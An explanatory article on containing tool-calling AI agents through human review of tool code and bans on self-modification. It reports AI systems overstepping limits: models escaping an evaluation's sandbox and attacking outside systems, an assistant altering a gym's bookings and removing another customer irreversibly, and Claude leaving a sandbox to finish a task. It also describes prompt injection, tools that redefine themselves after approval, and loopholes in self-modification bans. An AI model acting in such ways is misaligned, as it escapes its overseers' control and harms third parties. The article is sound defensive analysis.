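# Human review of tool code and limits on self-modification as containment for AI systems that call tools

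## What tool-calling AI systems are and what the two rules say

Human review of tool code and limits on self-modification are two rules for containing AI systems that act through other software. Such a system is built around a large language model, which takes in text and produces text. The model is connected to ordinary programs that do things like read a file or send an email. A program is a *tool* if the model can output a request to run it with inputs the model chooses. The first rule requires people to read the source code of every tool before the system may use it. The second forbids the system to alter its tools or itself. Both aim at *containment*, which means limits on what a system can do that hold whatever its model outputs. For example, leaving out the email program is containment, but instructing the model never to email strangers is not, because the model may fail to follow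 the instruction.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 tools in public repositories, all created between November 2024 and February 2026. These tools use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting tools to AI systems. A program that offers tools through MCP is called an *MCP server*. The paper defines a tool call as any request from a model that makes an outside system read, compute, change or send something, which includes looking up a balance as well as paying a bill. A system's *authority* is what it is technically able to read, change, send or run, and most of that authority comes from its tools.

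An invented example will make this concrete. A small firm runs an accounts assistant that answers questions about invoices and writes to suppliers. It has five tools:

- read_file returns the text of a file, from one folder only.
- query_ledger looks up entries in the firm's ledger and cannot change them.
- send_email sends a message from the firm's address.
- fetch_page retrieves a web page.
- run_script runs a script that the model supplies, for instance to add up a column of figures.

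### One tool call from start to finish

Suppose the firm's bookkeeper types, "Did we pay Harlow Paper's September invoice?" The question goes first to the *harness*, the software around the model that carries out its tool calls and returns the results. The textbook definition of an agentic language model, from *Agentic Large Language Models* by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), is a language model plus a harness.

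The harness combines the firm's standing instructions, the bookkeeper's question and a *tool description* for each of the five tools into one long text for the model. Each description states what the tool does and which inputs it takes. According to *Function calling*, a developer guide from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, these descriptions go into the system message, the block of instructions at the start of a conversation. The text does not include the tools' code. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the equivalent guide for the Claude models, states that Claude receives the description and later the result, but never the implementation.

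The model therefore relies on the description, which may not match the code. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) lets a tool's author label the tool as read-only or as one that may destroy data. A post on the protocol's blog, Model Context Protocol (2026), describes these labels as hints that carry no guarantee. The MCP specification requires software that connects to a server to treat the labels as untrusted unless the server is trustworthy.

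Next the model writes a request. In the format set out in Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, the request contains an identifier, the name of the tool (here query_ledger) and the input (here a supplier and a month). Anthropic writes, "The model never runs anything on its own." The request is only text, and the harness must act on it before anything touches the ledger.

Then the harness checks the request. OpenAI's sample code does about the least a harness can do: it compares the requested name with the tool names in its code and raises an error if none matches. This is a simple *approved list*, which names the tools a system may call and excludes all others. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) describes fuller harnesses that check permissions and inputs before a tool runs and sometimes pause for a person's consent. After the run, the harness may clean up the output, log it or store something in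 memory. In *Agentao*, Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026) build a whole system around the difference between the action a model proposes and the action the host software authorises.

The request passes, and the harness runs query_ledger with a database password that the model never receives. The tool returns a line of text: invoice 2210, £1,840, unpaid, due 31 October. The harness adds that line to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model, which either answers the bookkeeper or writes another request, perhaps for send_email. The loop runs until a reply contains no tool request, so one question can lead to a dozen calls without anyone watching.

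Some tools run outside the firm. Anthropic offers web search, page fetching and code execution on its own servers, where its software runs the loop and sends the customer's application a record of what ran and what came back. If fetch_page were a tool like these, the firm's staff would presumably have no source code to read, which would make the first of the two rules hard to apply.

Because the model produces only text, its effects depend on what surrounds it. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) collects figures on how large the difference can be. On a test of mobile-app programming, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 2% in one harness and 12% in another. Harmful behaviour varies as well. In July 2026 OpenAI's models bypassed the isolation of a cybersecurity evaluation and compromised systems outside it. OpenAI later reported, from preliminary experiments,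 that the measured tendency to attack out-of-scope systems could be more than a hundred times lower with the harness and instructions of its products than with its research set-up. That figure is the company's own, comes from a single evaluation, and mixes the effect of the harness with the effect of the instructions, so it supports the general point more strongly than it supports any particular number.

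### The two rules

The rules themselves are short:

1. People review the source of every tool that the system may call.
2. The system may not change those tools or itself.

In the first rule, *source review* means that people read a tool's code, description and dependencies (the other packages the code relies on) before they approve the tool. The rule also has to cover *skills*, which are installable packages of written instructions for an AI system, because they often include scripts that the system can run. To prevent a tool from changing after approval, the rule needs *locking*, which means technical measures that make the tool run only in the exact version the reviewers approved. Locking often uses a *content hash*, a short fingerprint computed from a file's bytes that changes when any byte changes.

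The second rule forbids *self-modification*, which here means a system changing its own tools, harness, permissions, stored instructions or model weights. The rationale for both rules is that people can read a tool's code far better than they can predict a model's output, so they review the code and then prevent the system from changing it.

Reviewing a tool is different from approving a call. When the firm's developer reviews send_email, she reads the code once, without knowing what messages it will later send, and checks that it sends the message it receives to the address it receives and does nothing else. When the bookkeeper is asked to approve a call, he looks at one message to one supplier and clicks yes or no, probably without ever having seen the code. A send_email tool that passes review will still send the firm's ledger to a stranger if the model supplies the ledger as the text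 and the stranger as the recipient.

Australia's cyber security agency, the Australian Signals Directorate, lists validation of third-party tools and human approval of high-impact actions as separate items in its recommendations of 24 July (ASD, 2026). The MCP specification recommends that a person should always be able to deny a call. In *L3M* (2026), a design for a harness that its own agents can extend, a person approves build files (scripts that compile and test a program) and separately answers requests to review single calls. By default, those requests appear only for irreversible calls that a limited grant of access doesn't already restrict.

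The two rules require people to review a tool's code before it is admitted, but they don't address checks on each call. There is a practical reason not to rely only on human approval of each call. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that users of its programming assistant approved roughly 93% of permission prompts, and that people pay less attention to each prompt as the number of prompts grows. This percentage doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the requests may have deserved approval, but a person who approves almost every request is a weak safeguard against a harmful one. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that vetting a tool before admission is not enough either, because a poisoned web page can still steer the next call. It proposes software that checks every call immediately before it runs. These observations are compatible because code review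 and call-by-call checks catch different problems.

### What "itself" covers

The second rule, which limits self-modification, is vaguer than it looks because "self" could refer to any of at least five modifiable parts of a tool-calling system.

The *tool code* is the most obvious part. An edit to query_ledger could turn a program that reads the ledger into one that also writes to it. The *approved list and permissions* can be changed without editing any tool's code. A new entry on the list gives the assistant a sixth tool, and a changed setting lets read_file read files outside its one folder. The *harness* carries out the checks and keeps the logs, so whoever can rewrite it can remove both. The harness may also run tools in a *sandbox*, an enclosed environment that restricts a program's access to files, network and other programs. Gertler and colleagues insist on separating the sandbox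 from the permissions, because each can fail while the other holds. A program inside an intact sandbox can still delete every file it has access to, and a strict approval policy can't restrain a program that has already escaped the sandbox.

*Stored notes and instructions* are the easiest part to overlook. Many systems keep files that the model reads at the start of each session, with the user's preferences or lessons from earlier work. These files hold no permissions. In the terms of *L3M*, text can influence what a model tries to do but not what the harness lets it do. But if the assistant once falsely writes down that Harlow Paper has new bank details, every later session starts from that claim. Anthropic describes this kind of poisoned memory as a growing problem, as more of what a model reads carries over between sessions.

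The *model weights* are the numbers, set during training, that determine which text the model produces. Changing them takes a training run or access to the files that hold them. A firm that rents its model over the network has neither, and neither does its assistant, so this part of the rule forbids only what the accounts assistant already can't do. It could be the hardest part to follow for a system inside an AI developer's own research department.

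Existing products do not come with the second rule built in, so an operator who wants it has to add it. Gertler and colleagues wrote an illustrative entry for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, based on its public documentation. They list instruction files, tool configurations, the choice of model, permission rules and the sandbox setting among the parts that may change, subject to the authority of the user or an administrator. The parts that may not change are those that somebody has protected with an enforced policy or file controls.

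The same paper gives a reason for treating the parts together. A system could edit a test to accept unfinished work, then give a new tool write access, then turn off the approval requirement for that tool. None of these steps has to look alarming on its own, but together they give the system more authority and leave fewer checks on its work.

*Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026) takes a less strict position than the second rule. It surveys systems that rewrite their own harness to perform better, and accepts the practice as long as the harness never controls its own permission boundaries, the scripts that grade it or its audit logs, and no rewritten version grants itself wider access than its predecessor had. The rest of the harness may change. The second rule forbids the system from changing any part of its harness, which is simpler to state and to check but gives up whatever the system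 might have gained by improving its own tools.

### Where the harm would come from

Whether the rules are good depends on what they are meant to prevent. Four sources of harm are relevant, and they differ in who, if anyone, is at fault.

A careless author can make a tool unsafe without meaning any harm. In a post on the security problems of MCP, the programmer Willison (2025) shows a small notification tool that passes the text of a message straight to the operating system's command line, so a message containing certain characters could run as a command. A competent reader of the code ought to spot this flaw quickly.

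The tool's author may also be malicious. The same post relays a warning about tools that redefine themselves. A user could approve a harmless-looking tool on the first day, and within a week it could be sending the user's access keys to an attacker. Anthropic points out that people can read a locally installed tool and keep it at a fixed version, whereas a tool on someone else's server can change its behaviour at any time after approval.

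In the third case the tools work correctly, but the model goes wrong because of what it reads. *Prompt injection* is text in material a model reads that makes it follow someone else's instructions. ASD's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) describes these systems as a language model with external tools, data sources, memory and planning workflows. Much of what passes through the tools and data sources comes from strangers. On its website, ASD gives the example of a phishing email that causes an email-monitoring system to download malware. The accounts assistant is vulnerable to the same kind of attack because anyone can send the firm an invoice. If a PDF in the shared folder contains a request for a copy of the ledger, read_file will correctly pass that request to the model with the rest of the text.

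The last source is a model that pursues something nobody asked for, with no attacker involved. In August 2026, ASD (2026) drew attention to a news report about an AI assistant and an Australian gym. A user wanted places in classes, and the assistant pursued that goal by means the user had not chosen. It altered the booking system to reserve places further ahead than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list, which the user had not approved and the assistant could not reverse. Anthropic reports similar behaviour in its own models, including one case in which Claude got out of a sandbox to finish a task, and warns that more capable models make fewer mistakes but find more unexpected ways around restrictions.

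Anthropic's own list of risks also includes users who direct the system to do harm, deliberately or through carelessness. The two rules are not aimed at these users, though users cannot misuse a tool through the system if the system lacks it. Source review directly addresses careless and malicious tool authors, at least in principle. The rules protect only indirectly against a model that has been misled or has a plan of its own, by determining which tools it has and preventing it from making new ones.

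## Why review the tools and forbid the system to change them

The case for the two rules is a short argument with three premises:

1. Every effect the system has on the world passes through a tool on the approved list.
2. The system cannot alter any approved tool.
3. The reviewers have correctly bounded what each tool can do, whatever input it receives.

The system can therefore do only what some sequence of approved calls can do. The accounts assistant changes nothing until it calls one of the five tools. The program that then runs is the one the reviewers read, so its effect falls within the bound they found. The same is true of every later call. Let s be the state of the firm's files, ledger and mail at the start, and let B be the operation that takes a set of states and returns every state that one approved call, with any input, could produce from any of them. After n calls, the assistant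 can only have reached a state in Bⁿ({s}), the result of applying B n times to {s}.

The argument is attractive because it assumes nothing about the model. The bound on each tool covers every input, so it holds whether the model is accurate, confused or misled by malicious instructions in an invoice. But the bound can still permit a great deal. Reviewers can state a tight bound for read_file, which returns text from one folder and changes nothing. In contrast, send_email may send any text to any address, and run_script may do whatever a script can do inside the sandbox. The argument also doesn't rule out harm from a sequence of calls that each look safe.

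### Effects that bypass the tools

Computer scientists worked on a similar problem half a century ago, with borrowed programs in place of language models. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered a customer who runs someone else's program on private data and wants to be sure that it cannot pass the data to the program's owner. The most obvious leak is a file that the owner can open later. Less obviously, the program can encode a few bits in the amount of the bill for its use, because the owner gets a copy. It can also vary how heavily it uses the machine, in a pattern that a second program detects from changes in the machine's performance. Lampson called this last kind of leak a covert channel, because nobody meant it to carry information. He doubted that any rigorous method could identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity.

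For the accounts assistant, the plainest exception to the premise is its replies, which the bookkeeper reads without any tool carrying them. If a reply gives false new bank details for Harlow Paper, he may send the money himself. Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016), in *The AGI Containment Problem*, took this danger seriously for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human ability across most tasks. They cite experiments in which the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky played a confined AI and talked human gatekeepers into letting him out, although they had money at stake. Others replicated the result. Babcock and his co-authors conclude that, past some level of intelligence, an untrusted system shouldn't hold two-way conversations. The experiments had humans on both sides, so they are evidence about gatekeepers more than about any AI system. A firm that wants its questions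 answered can't adopt this remedy. It has to accept that the argument doesn't cover replies and guard against their effects in some other way, such as by confirming new bank details over the phone.

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight design principles for controlling what programs may access, two of which apply directly to the approved list. *Complete mediation* means that the system checks every access to every object for authority, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. A harness that normally checks the approved list on each call but skips the check after a crash would violate this principle. *Fail-safe defaults* means that the system grants access only where somebody has given permission. The reason is that a mistake in a list of permitted tools tends to block something useful, which people notice quickly, while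 a mistake in a list of forbidden tools tends to let something through, perhaps without anyone noticing.

Lampson also set out rules for the programs that a confined program calls. The safest would be *total isolation*, under which a confined program calls no other program, but he considered this quite impractical. He replaced it with *transitivity*, the rule that if a confined program calls another program that the customer doesn't trust, the called program must be confined too. Under this rule, source review is a way to decide which tools to trust. It can't cover the scripts that run_script receives, because the model writes them after the review is over. Those scripts have to run confined, so the sandbox matters more for run_script than for query_ledger.

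### Edits that void a review

If the assistant can edit its tools, it could give query_ledger write access. The developer's finding that the tool only reads would then apply only to the old code, which no longer runs.

The ban on self-modification has to cover more than the tool files. Saltzer and Schroeder give the example of working out whether a user called O'Hara could get access to a file. One has to check whether O'Hara has access now, whether he may change the record of who has access, whether he may change the record of who may change that record, and so on. The same questions apply to the assistant. Can it write to the ledger? Can it edit query_ledger, or put a different program on the approved list? Can it change the setting that decides who edits the list? The questions have to end at something the assistant cannot change. The premise that the system cannot alter an approved tool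 therefore also means that it cannot alter the list, the permissions or the harness.

Saltzer and Schroeder show how hardware can supply such an end point. A processor register holds the limits of the memory a program may use. Only a controlling program, the supervisor, may load new limits, and a single bit marks whether the supervisor is running. An ordinary program can turn that bit on only through an instruction that simultaneously transfers control to the supervisor. The mechanism therefore protects its own settings as well as the users' data.

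In the design that Babcock and colleagues sketch, an AGI could start running arbitrary code within its own process either through a self-modification mechanism its builders may have given it, such as the ability to write new modules for itself, or by exploiting a flaw in how the software handles memory. Builders can prevent the first by leaving the mechanism out, but memory flaws are harder to prevent because nobody introduces them on purpose. For future work, Babcock and colleagues suggest a program that would inspect a virtual machine (a simulated computer running inside a real one) and determine whether it was running any code absent from a list of permitted code, which is close to what locking now aims to do.

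Fixed parts also make it easier to recover from an attack. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) compares fixed systems with systems that update their own weights, memory and tools. In a fixed system, defenders can rely on the weights and tool set staying the same, and a reset clears out a successful prompt injection. A self-modifying system may have saved the injected instruction in its memory or built it into a new tool, in which case the instruction survives the reset. The tools such a system writes for itself also have no outside record of who checked them.

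Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that AI systems are less likely to try to improve themselves than most people assume, because a system able to do so would have reason to fear more capable systems, including those its own improvements produced. Even if this is right, it offers little reassurance about small changes. An assistant could give query_ledger write access to finish a task without creating a more capable system that it would have reason to fear. It could also make a change by following instructions in a poisoned invoice, without any desire to improve itself.

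### Flaws that a lock preserves

Locking the tools without reviewing them keeps any existing flaws in place. Suppose query_ledger contains a mistake that lets certain supplier names alter ledger entries, and nobody read the code closely enough to spot it. The assistant can't edit the tool, and every request goes through the approved list, but a request containing one of those names can still change the ledger. A matching content hash shows that the file hasn't changed since it was approved, not that it was safe at the time.

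Lampson wrote that a borrowed program can injure its customer by leaking data or by failing to do what its owner advertised. He hoped for technical safeguards against leaks, but saw no general technical solution to the second problem "short of program certification". Source review is a modest form of certification. Lampson also pointed out that wrong outputs leave the customer with evidence, whereas a leak generally leaves no sign. The firm would eventually notice if an accounts assistant added up invoices wrongly, but it might never notice if the assistant's email tool sent a hidden copy of each message elsewhere.

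Ordinary use won't reveal flaws of this kind either. Saltzer and Schroeder explain that people rarely try improper routes into a system in normal use, so an error that opens one can go unnoticed. They concluded that someone has to inspect protection software line by line, and that this works only if the design is small and simple. Another of their principles, *least privilege*, reduces the work further. If each program has only the access its job requires, fewer programs could have caused any given misuse, so people have fewer to audit.

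Even then the reviewers can't be certain. Saltzer and Schroeder call preventing all unauthorised use a negative requirement. Proving that a system meets it would mean showing that somebody had anticipated every possible threat. They report that attempts to break into a large number of general-purpose systems of their time all succeeded. They also warn that mechanisms which are logically impossible to defeat can create false confidence in the system around them. This warning applies to the argument above, which is logically sound, because the firm can have only some degree of confidence that its reviewers bounded every tool correctly.

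That confidence falls quickly as the number of tools grows. Suppose, for illustration, that reviewers miss a serious flaw in 2% of the tools they approve, independently for each tool. The chance that all five of the firm's tools stay within their bounds is 0.98⁵, or about 90%. For 200 tools, it is 0.98²⁰⁰, or under 2%.

Babcock and colleagues imagine a very capable system that learns to play *Super Mario Brothers*, with a high score as its only objective. Human players have already found bugs in the game that let them run arbitrary code. To raise its score, the system might find these bugs too, and then others that let it run code on the computer hosting the game. A reviewer who assumed that pressing buttons could only move Mario would have badly underestimated what the system could do, even though nobody had changed the game's code beforehand.

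They respond by layering protections, so that an attacker who breaks one still faces the next, and by adding detectors that alert the developers before the attacker gets further. They do not regard any single mechanism as sufficient. Sandboxes and virtual machines both had known vulnerabilities at the time, and researchers were still finding new ones.

### Known algorithms and no self-improvement

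A more ambitious version of the ban on self-modification comes from writing about much more powerful AI. *Known-algorithm non-self-improving agent*, an explanatory article on the website Arbital, describes designs in which the first AI powerful enough to be decisive runs on algorithms that people understand and does not modify itself extensively. Its advantage could come from a very large computer cluster. Its builders would continuously monitor its processes and the problems it was trying to solve.

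Such a design would simplify several research problems. One is *reflective stability*, or whether a system that can change how it thinks would keep its goals and safeguards. Another is *ontology identification*, the task of finding which parts of the system's internal picture of the world correspond to the things people care about. That task is easier when the system keeps building that picture in the same way. Dangerous capabilities would also be easier to limit in a system that does not give itself new ones.

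In return, the builders give up whatever capability the system could have gained by improving itself. Nobody knows how much that is or at what stage of development it would matter, and therefore whether a project under this restriction could get ahead of less cautious ones. Arbital gives this as one reason why the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI alignment research group, does not study only such designs.

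The page also warns that intending to build such a system doesn't guarantee the result. Humans can't edit their own brains, but they don't always think the way they would like to, so they made calculators from materials around them and did arithmetic differently. A system that thinks very differently from how it would prefer to think might build similar aids. People would then have to supervise it constantly and might still miss some cases.

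The accounts assistant can already run scripts through run_script. If it can also save one and run it again next month, it has in effect made a sixth tool that nobody reviewed, without editing itself or any of the five approved tools. The three-premise argument still holds, because the script can do only what run_script allows. But the review didn't cover what this particular script does, so the firm is relying entirely on the sandbox.

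### Is self-modification a separate problem?

A commenter on the Arbital page rejects the distinction the design depends on, seeing no meaningful difference between self-modification and AI systems doing AI design. The commenter associates the page with strong intuitions held by "Eliezer", evidently Yudkowsky. The commenter argues that researchers already use powerful software to build AI, and that this software will improve, probably smoothly, until human help no longer speeds up the work. Depending on the tools, people could end up understanding the resulting systems better or worse. If people can control an AI system that doesn't modify itself, the commenter doesn't see why self-modification should change the character of the problem.

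The commenter does see a danger if AI systems become very good at designing AI while remaining poor at helping people control it. But the commenter attributes this danger to the systems' uneven abilities, and argues that declining their help amounts to choosing slower, less efficient AI and hoping that everyone else does the same. If a system builds new AI without permission, the commenter says, people have already lost control. The ban would matter much in its own right only if progress were so fast that an unauthorised system inside a careful project could outgrow the project before anyone stopped it.

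The reply accepts that last scenario as the one to worry about, but argues that AI systems which create other AI algorithms will probably not help at all with control. Its example is Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that improved itself to some extent but left every problem of control to Lenat. The reply exempts ordinary neural network training, which could be called self-improvement, because it doesn't change the algorithm so much that people no longer understand what is going on. The restriction is useful if a well-resourced organisation can reach advanced AI with algorithms it understands, and can give up the gains from algorithms it understands less well without falling behind a smaller competitor.

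The commenter remains unconvinced by "not at all". People can test whether a new AI design works, but judging whether it is under control may require human opinion, which is slow and expensive. The commenter grants that this might make control work a comparative strength of humans, and that keeping the same designs for longer could make control work somewhat easier, but neither point establishes a difference in kind.

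The commenter has the stronger argument about the word "self". Even the reply sets its limit at what people can still understand, and a system could exceed that limit as easily by designing another system as by editing its own code. For the accounts assistant, though, the reason for the ban is that a review covers only the code the reviewers read, which doesn't depend on any forecast about AI research. The objection does expose a loophole in a rule that mentions only the system "itself". Such a rule would barely restrict an assistant that may not change its own harness but may set up a second assistant with a looser one.

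### Self-improvement with human approval

The wording of the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) closes that loophole. It rules out AI systems that can replicate or upgrade themselves unless a person has explicitly approved the step and helps to carry it out, and it applies this both to exact copies and to the creation of new AI systems of similar or greater abilities. The statement came from a meeting in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024, part of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between researchers from China and elsewhere. According to Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’*, the signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao.

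The statement requires a person's assistance as well as approval, so clicking "yes" and leaving the system to carry out the upgrade would not satisfy it. It also concerns what a system is able to do, which matches the idea of containment, so a system that could improve itself unaided violates it even if it never has improved itself. The statement permits self-improvement with human involvement, but the rule for the accounts assistant forbids the system to make the change at all. The firm's developer can still replace query_ledger with a better version, but she has to do it herself and review the result.

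The statement places the burden of proof on developers, who should use rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs to show convincingly that their systems will not cross the lines. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* later proposed that developers make this case to their national authorities. The equivalent demonstration for a firm with five tools would be fairly modest. The firm would need a record of what the reviewers read and evidence that the assistant cannot change it. A developer whose AI systems help to build their successors would find it much harder to say which changes a person had approved and assisted, and which the system had in practice made alone.

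## Deciding which tools can go on the approved list

Before anyone reads a tool's code, somebody has to decide whether the system needs the tool at all. A tool that stays off the list takes no time to review, and nobody can exploit a flaw in it through the system. The people who run the system can make this choice in four steps:

1. List every route by which the system can affect anything outside the model.
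2. Record what each route lets the system read, change, send and run.
3. Remove whatever the task does not need.
4. Replace each remaining broad tool with the narrowest one that does the job.

### Taking the inventory

The firm can start its inventory for the accounts assistant with the tool descriptions that the harness sends to the model, but it should also list the replies that the bookkeeper reads, the notes that the harness keeps between sessions, and any program that runs when the harness starts. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three vulnerabilities in Claude Code in which code ran at start-up before the user had agreed to anything. In the simplest case, a developer downloaded a project whose settings file included a command, and Claude Code ran it before asking whether the developer trusted the folder. The model never requested the command, so an inventory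 of the model's tools would have missed it.

An inventory is easier to complete if the system runs in an environment that blocks all network traffic except to one gateway, which supplies the tools and enforces limits on their use. The operator can then read most of the inventory from the gateway's settings. Brooker recommends this setup for systems that run in the cloud in *Agent Safety is a Box*. He works on agent safety at Amazon Web Services, which sells the products he describes.

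The record for each tool should cover what it could do with any input, which may be far more than it normally does. It should also cover the credentials the tool uses. If query_ledger logs in with a database account that can write, only the tool's code prevents the assistant from changing the ledger. If the account can only read, even a badly written query_ledger can't change an entry. *L3M* has a good example of such a record. It lists 25 kinds of effect, from reading the clock to running commands without a sandbox. For each one, it gives the permission that allows it, what a tool can do with it, and whether the harness can undo it.

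Surapani and colleagues apply least privilege at five levels: which tools the model can see, whether the current step needs the chosen tool, which inputs the tool accepts, how much data it returns to the model, and how much authority a sub-agent receives. An operator can settle most of these in advance by choosing the tools, restricting their inputs and trimming their output. Only the harness can check whether a particular step needs a tool, and it does so while the system runs.

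### Removing tools that the task does not need

*LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, a guide from the software security non-profit OWASP, gives the example of an assistant that summarises a user's email. The assistant only needs to read messages, so its mail tool shouldn't be able to send or delete them.

Leaving such extras in place means trusting the model to ignore them. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, tested whether models do. They wrote 544 simulated tasks, each with three narrow tools and three broad ones, and checked that any of the six could do the job. The narrow tools sometimes failed with a temporary error, such as a lost connection. They then counted the tasks in which a model used a broad tool before trying every narrow one.

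Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30% of tasks. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small model that anyone can download, and under 10% for GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Failures made this more common. GPT-5.2 chose a broad tool straight away in only 5 tasks, but did so after trying one narrow tool in 13 tasks and after trying two in 35. The researchers deliberately made the narrow tools fail, so everyday rates are probably lower.

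Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, tested a simple remedy on the same tasks. They added a note to each tool description giving the tool's type of access (read, write or administer) and a privilege rating from 1 to 10. The notes reduced premature use of broad tools by up to 19.3 percentage points, which halved the rate for the model with the largest drop. Notes in the same format about response times had no such effect.

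On most models, however, the privilege notes mainly delayed the use of a broad tool until the model had tried all the narrow ones. The notes worked better alongside an instruction to use the least powerful tool. In the best configuration, the share of tasks that the model completed without any broad tool rose from 18.8% to 51.1%. Parkinson and colleagues therefore recommend using the notes in addition to enforced limits. If the operator takes the broad tool off the list, the model can't choose it, however often the narrow ones fail. Some tasks will then have to wait until a narrow tool works again.

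### Tools that can run any program

The code of run_script might be thirty lines long. It passes the text of a script to an interpreter (a program that executes code supplied as text) and returns the output. A reviewer could read the code in ten minutes and find nothing wrong, but what the tool does depends almost entirely on the script, so approving run_script means approving every program that anyone could write for that interpreter. The same is true of a *shell*, the program behind a command line, and of some tools that sound more limited, such as a database tool that accepts any query the model writes.

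A single unrestricted tool can undo the restrictions on all the others. *Building an Internal Coding Agent at Zup* (Pinto, Camargo and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happened with CodeGen, the programming assistant of the Brazilian software company Zup. CodeGen could read files, edit them and run shell commands. The team found that blocking direct file deletion achieved little while the shell remained open, because a shell command can also delete files. They concluded that restrictions have to cover the whole set of tools consistently.

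Pinto and colleagues call the shell their most useful and most dangerous tool. They kept it because developers need it to run tests and build software, but they added safeguards. An administrator can block the shell completely or forbid particular commands, a user can require approval for every command, and the system logs each one. The report describes one team's experience and doesn't count how often the safeguards failed, but the reasoning doesn't depend on a count because a single unblocked route is enough to delete a file. Forbidding particular commands is the weakest of these safeguards because a short program can usually do the same thing without them.

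It therefore helps to check the inventory for each effect the firm wants to prevent, as well as tool by tool. To prevent the assistant from deleting files, for example, the firm should look for every tool that could delete one, and change or remove them all.

Both OWASP and Android Developers' *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities*, a guide from Google, advise replacing open-ended tools with ones that do a single job. Zup's editing tool, for example, only replaces one passage with another, though the team chose this design for reliability, because models often leave out parts of a long file when they rewrite it. Brooker shows how to narrow a tool by restricting its inputs. In his example, a gateway lets a customer-service system issue refunds only below 500, but that cap alone wouldn't prevent a thousand refunds of 499. He also describes a stricter rule that limits each order to one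 refund of no more than the purchase price. The company can then calculate its maximum loss without predicting what the model will do.

### Local tools and remote services

The developer can keep a local tool at the version she read, but the operator of a remote service can change it after she approves it. *ETDI* (2025), a proposal for securing MCP tools, explains why the firm might not notice. The operator doesn't have to tell anyone about a change, and the software that connects to the server typically doesn't fetch the tool's full definition again before each call to compare it with the approved one. If the tool keeps its name, the user may never be asked to approve it again. Even if the software did compare definitions, it would miss a change to the code that left the definition the same.

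*Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) examined all 21,643 servers in the public MCP registry in August 2026 to measure how often published tools change. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one published version, 51.1% had changed their advertised description, software packages or network address, and 40.6% had done so without changing any identifier. Many of these changes could be harmless, because even a reworded description counts. More worryingly, 370 servers (4.2%) had moved their network address to a different host while keeping their name. The registry doesn't store tool definitions, so these figures don't measure how often the tools themselves began to behave differently.

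Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeID*, tested behaviour directly by repeatedly sending requests to 59 tools from 16 published servers over eleven weeks, always using the same versions. Seven tools stopped giving the responses that the researchers had recorded. A different response doesn't prove that the program changed, since a tool may pass on data from somewhere else, but it shows that a tool's responses can change even when its version is fixed. For example, if query_ledger runs in the firm's office but gets its entries from an online accounting service, the firm controls only the query code, and the service's operator controls the rest.

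The safest option for a remote tool is to replace it with a local one. A firm that can't do this might rely on someone else's review. Anthropic runs a directory of *connectors*, which link Claude to outside services. According to Anthropic's *Connector verification*, the label "Verified" means that Anthropic has reviewed a connector for quality and security, "Community" means that it has passed only automated checks, and "Custom" means that the user added it without Anthropic's review. Under Anthropic's *review criteria*, staff run a functional test of each tool before verifying a connector. This test can show that a tool works, but it may reveal little about what else the server does with the data. Anthropic also asks developers to label every tool as read-only or destructive, so the firm has to rely on the developer to label them accurately. The developer can change the tools at any time,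 even after verification.

The firm can also limit the damage a bad service could do. Anthropic advises treating any remote tool outside its directory as untrusted and trying it on fake data first. A service could behave well during the trial and change a month later, so the firm should also restrict its access permanently, for instance with a login that can read invoices but not alter them. Claude Code and Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop assistant for office work, send tool calls through proxies, which are intermediary programs that enforce rules on file and network access and can inspect a result before the model reads it.

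Another option is to keep testing the service. Chen and colleagues propose recording a tool's responses to a set of test inputs at approval. Software later resends a secret random selection of those inputs and rejects the tool if its responses differ too much. If a changed tool responds differently to a share p of the recorded inputs, and any mismatch leads to rejection, the chance that m random tests all miss the change is roughly (1 − p)ᵐ. When p is 5%, 32 tests miss it about 19% of the time, and 64 tests about 4% of the time.

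If p is zero, however, no number of tests will help. A service that returns the right answers while copying the firm's data to a stranger passes every time, as does one that was already returning false answers when the reviewers recorded its responses. In the researchers' trials, two altered tools always passed because none of the recorded inputs triggered the change. Each test is also a real call, which is fine for a service that looks up exchange rates but not for one that makes payments.

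### Ranking tools by undo and reach

The remaining tools will still differ in how much harm one bad call could do. *L3M*, from researchers at Amazon, ranks tools by whether the harness can undo their effects and whether someone limited their reach in advance.

The harness rates each kind of effect as read-only, reversible, reversible only for the agent's own records, or irreversible. A tool receives the worst rating among the effects it uses, which places it in one of four tiers called jail, tame, feral and wild. However, if limits set in advance cover every effect a tool uses, the tool counts as tame even when nobody can undo what it does. L3M enforces these limits with *capability tokens*, which the harness creates at start-up from the permissions a person has granted. For example, a network token contains the list of hosts that a tool may contact. The build process rejects any tool whose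 code tries to forge a token.

Writing a file is tame because the harness saves the old contents first and can restore them. Fetching a web page can't be undone once the request has left the computer, but it is still tame because the token lists the permitted hosts. A shell command is wild because the harness can neither undo it nor limit in advance what it affects. By default, a second model reviews every shell command, and the harness sends the command to a person only if the two models still disagree after a short exchange.

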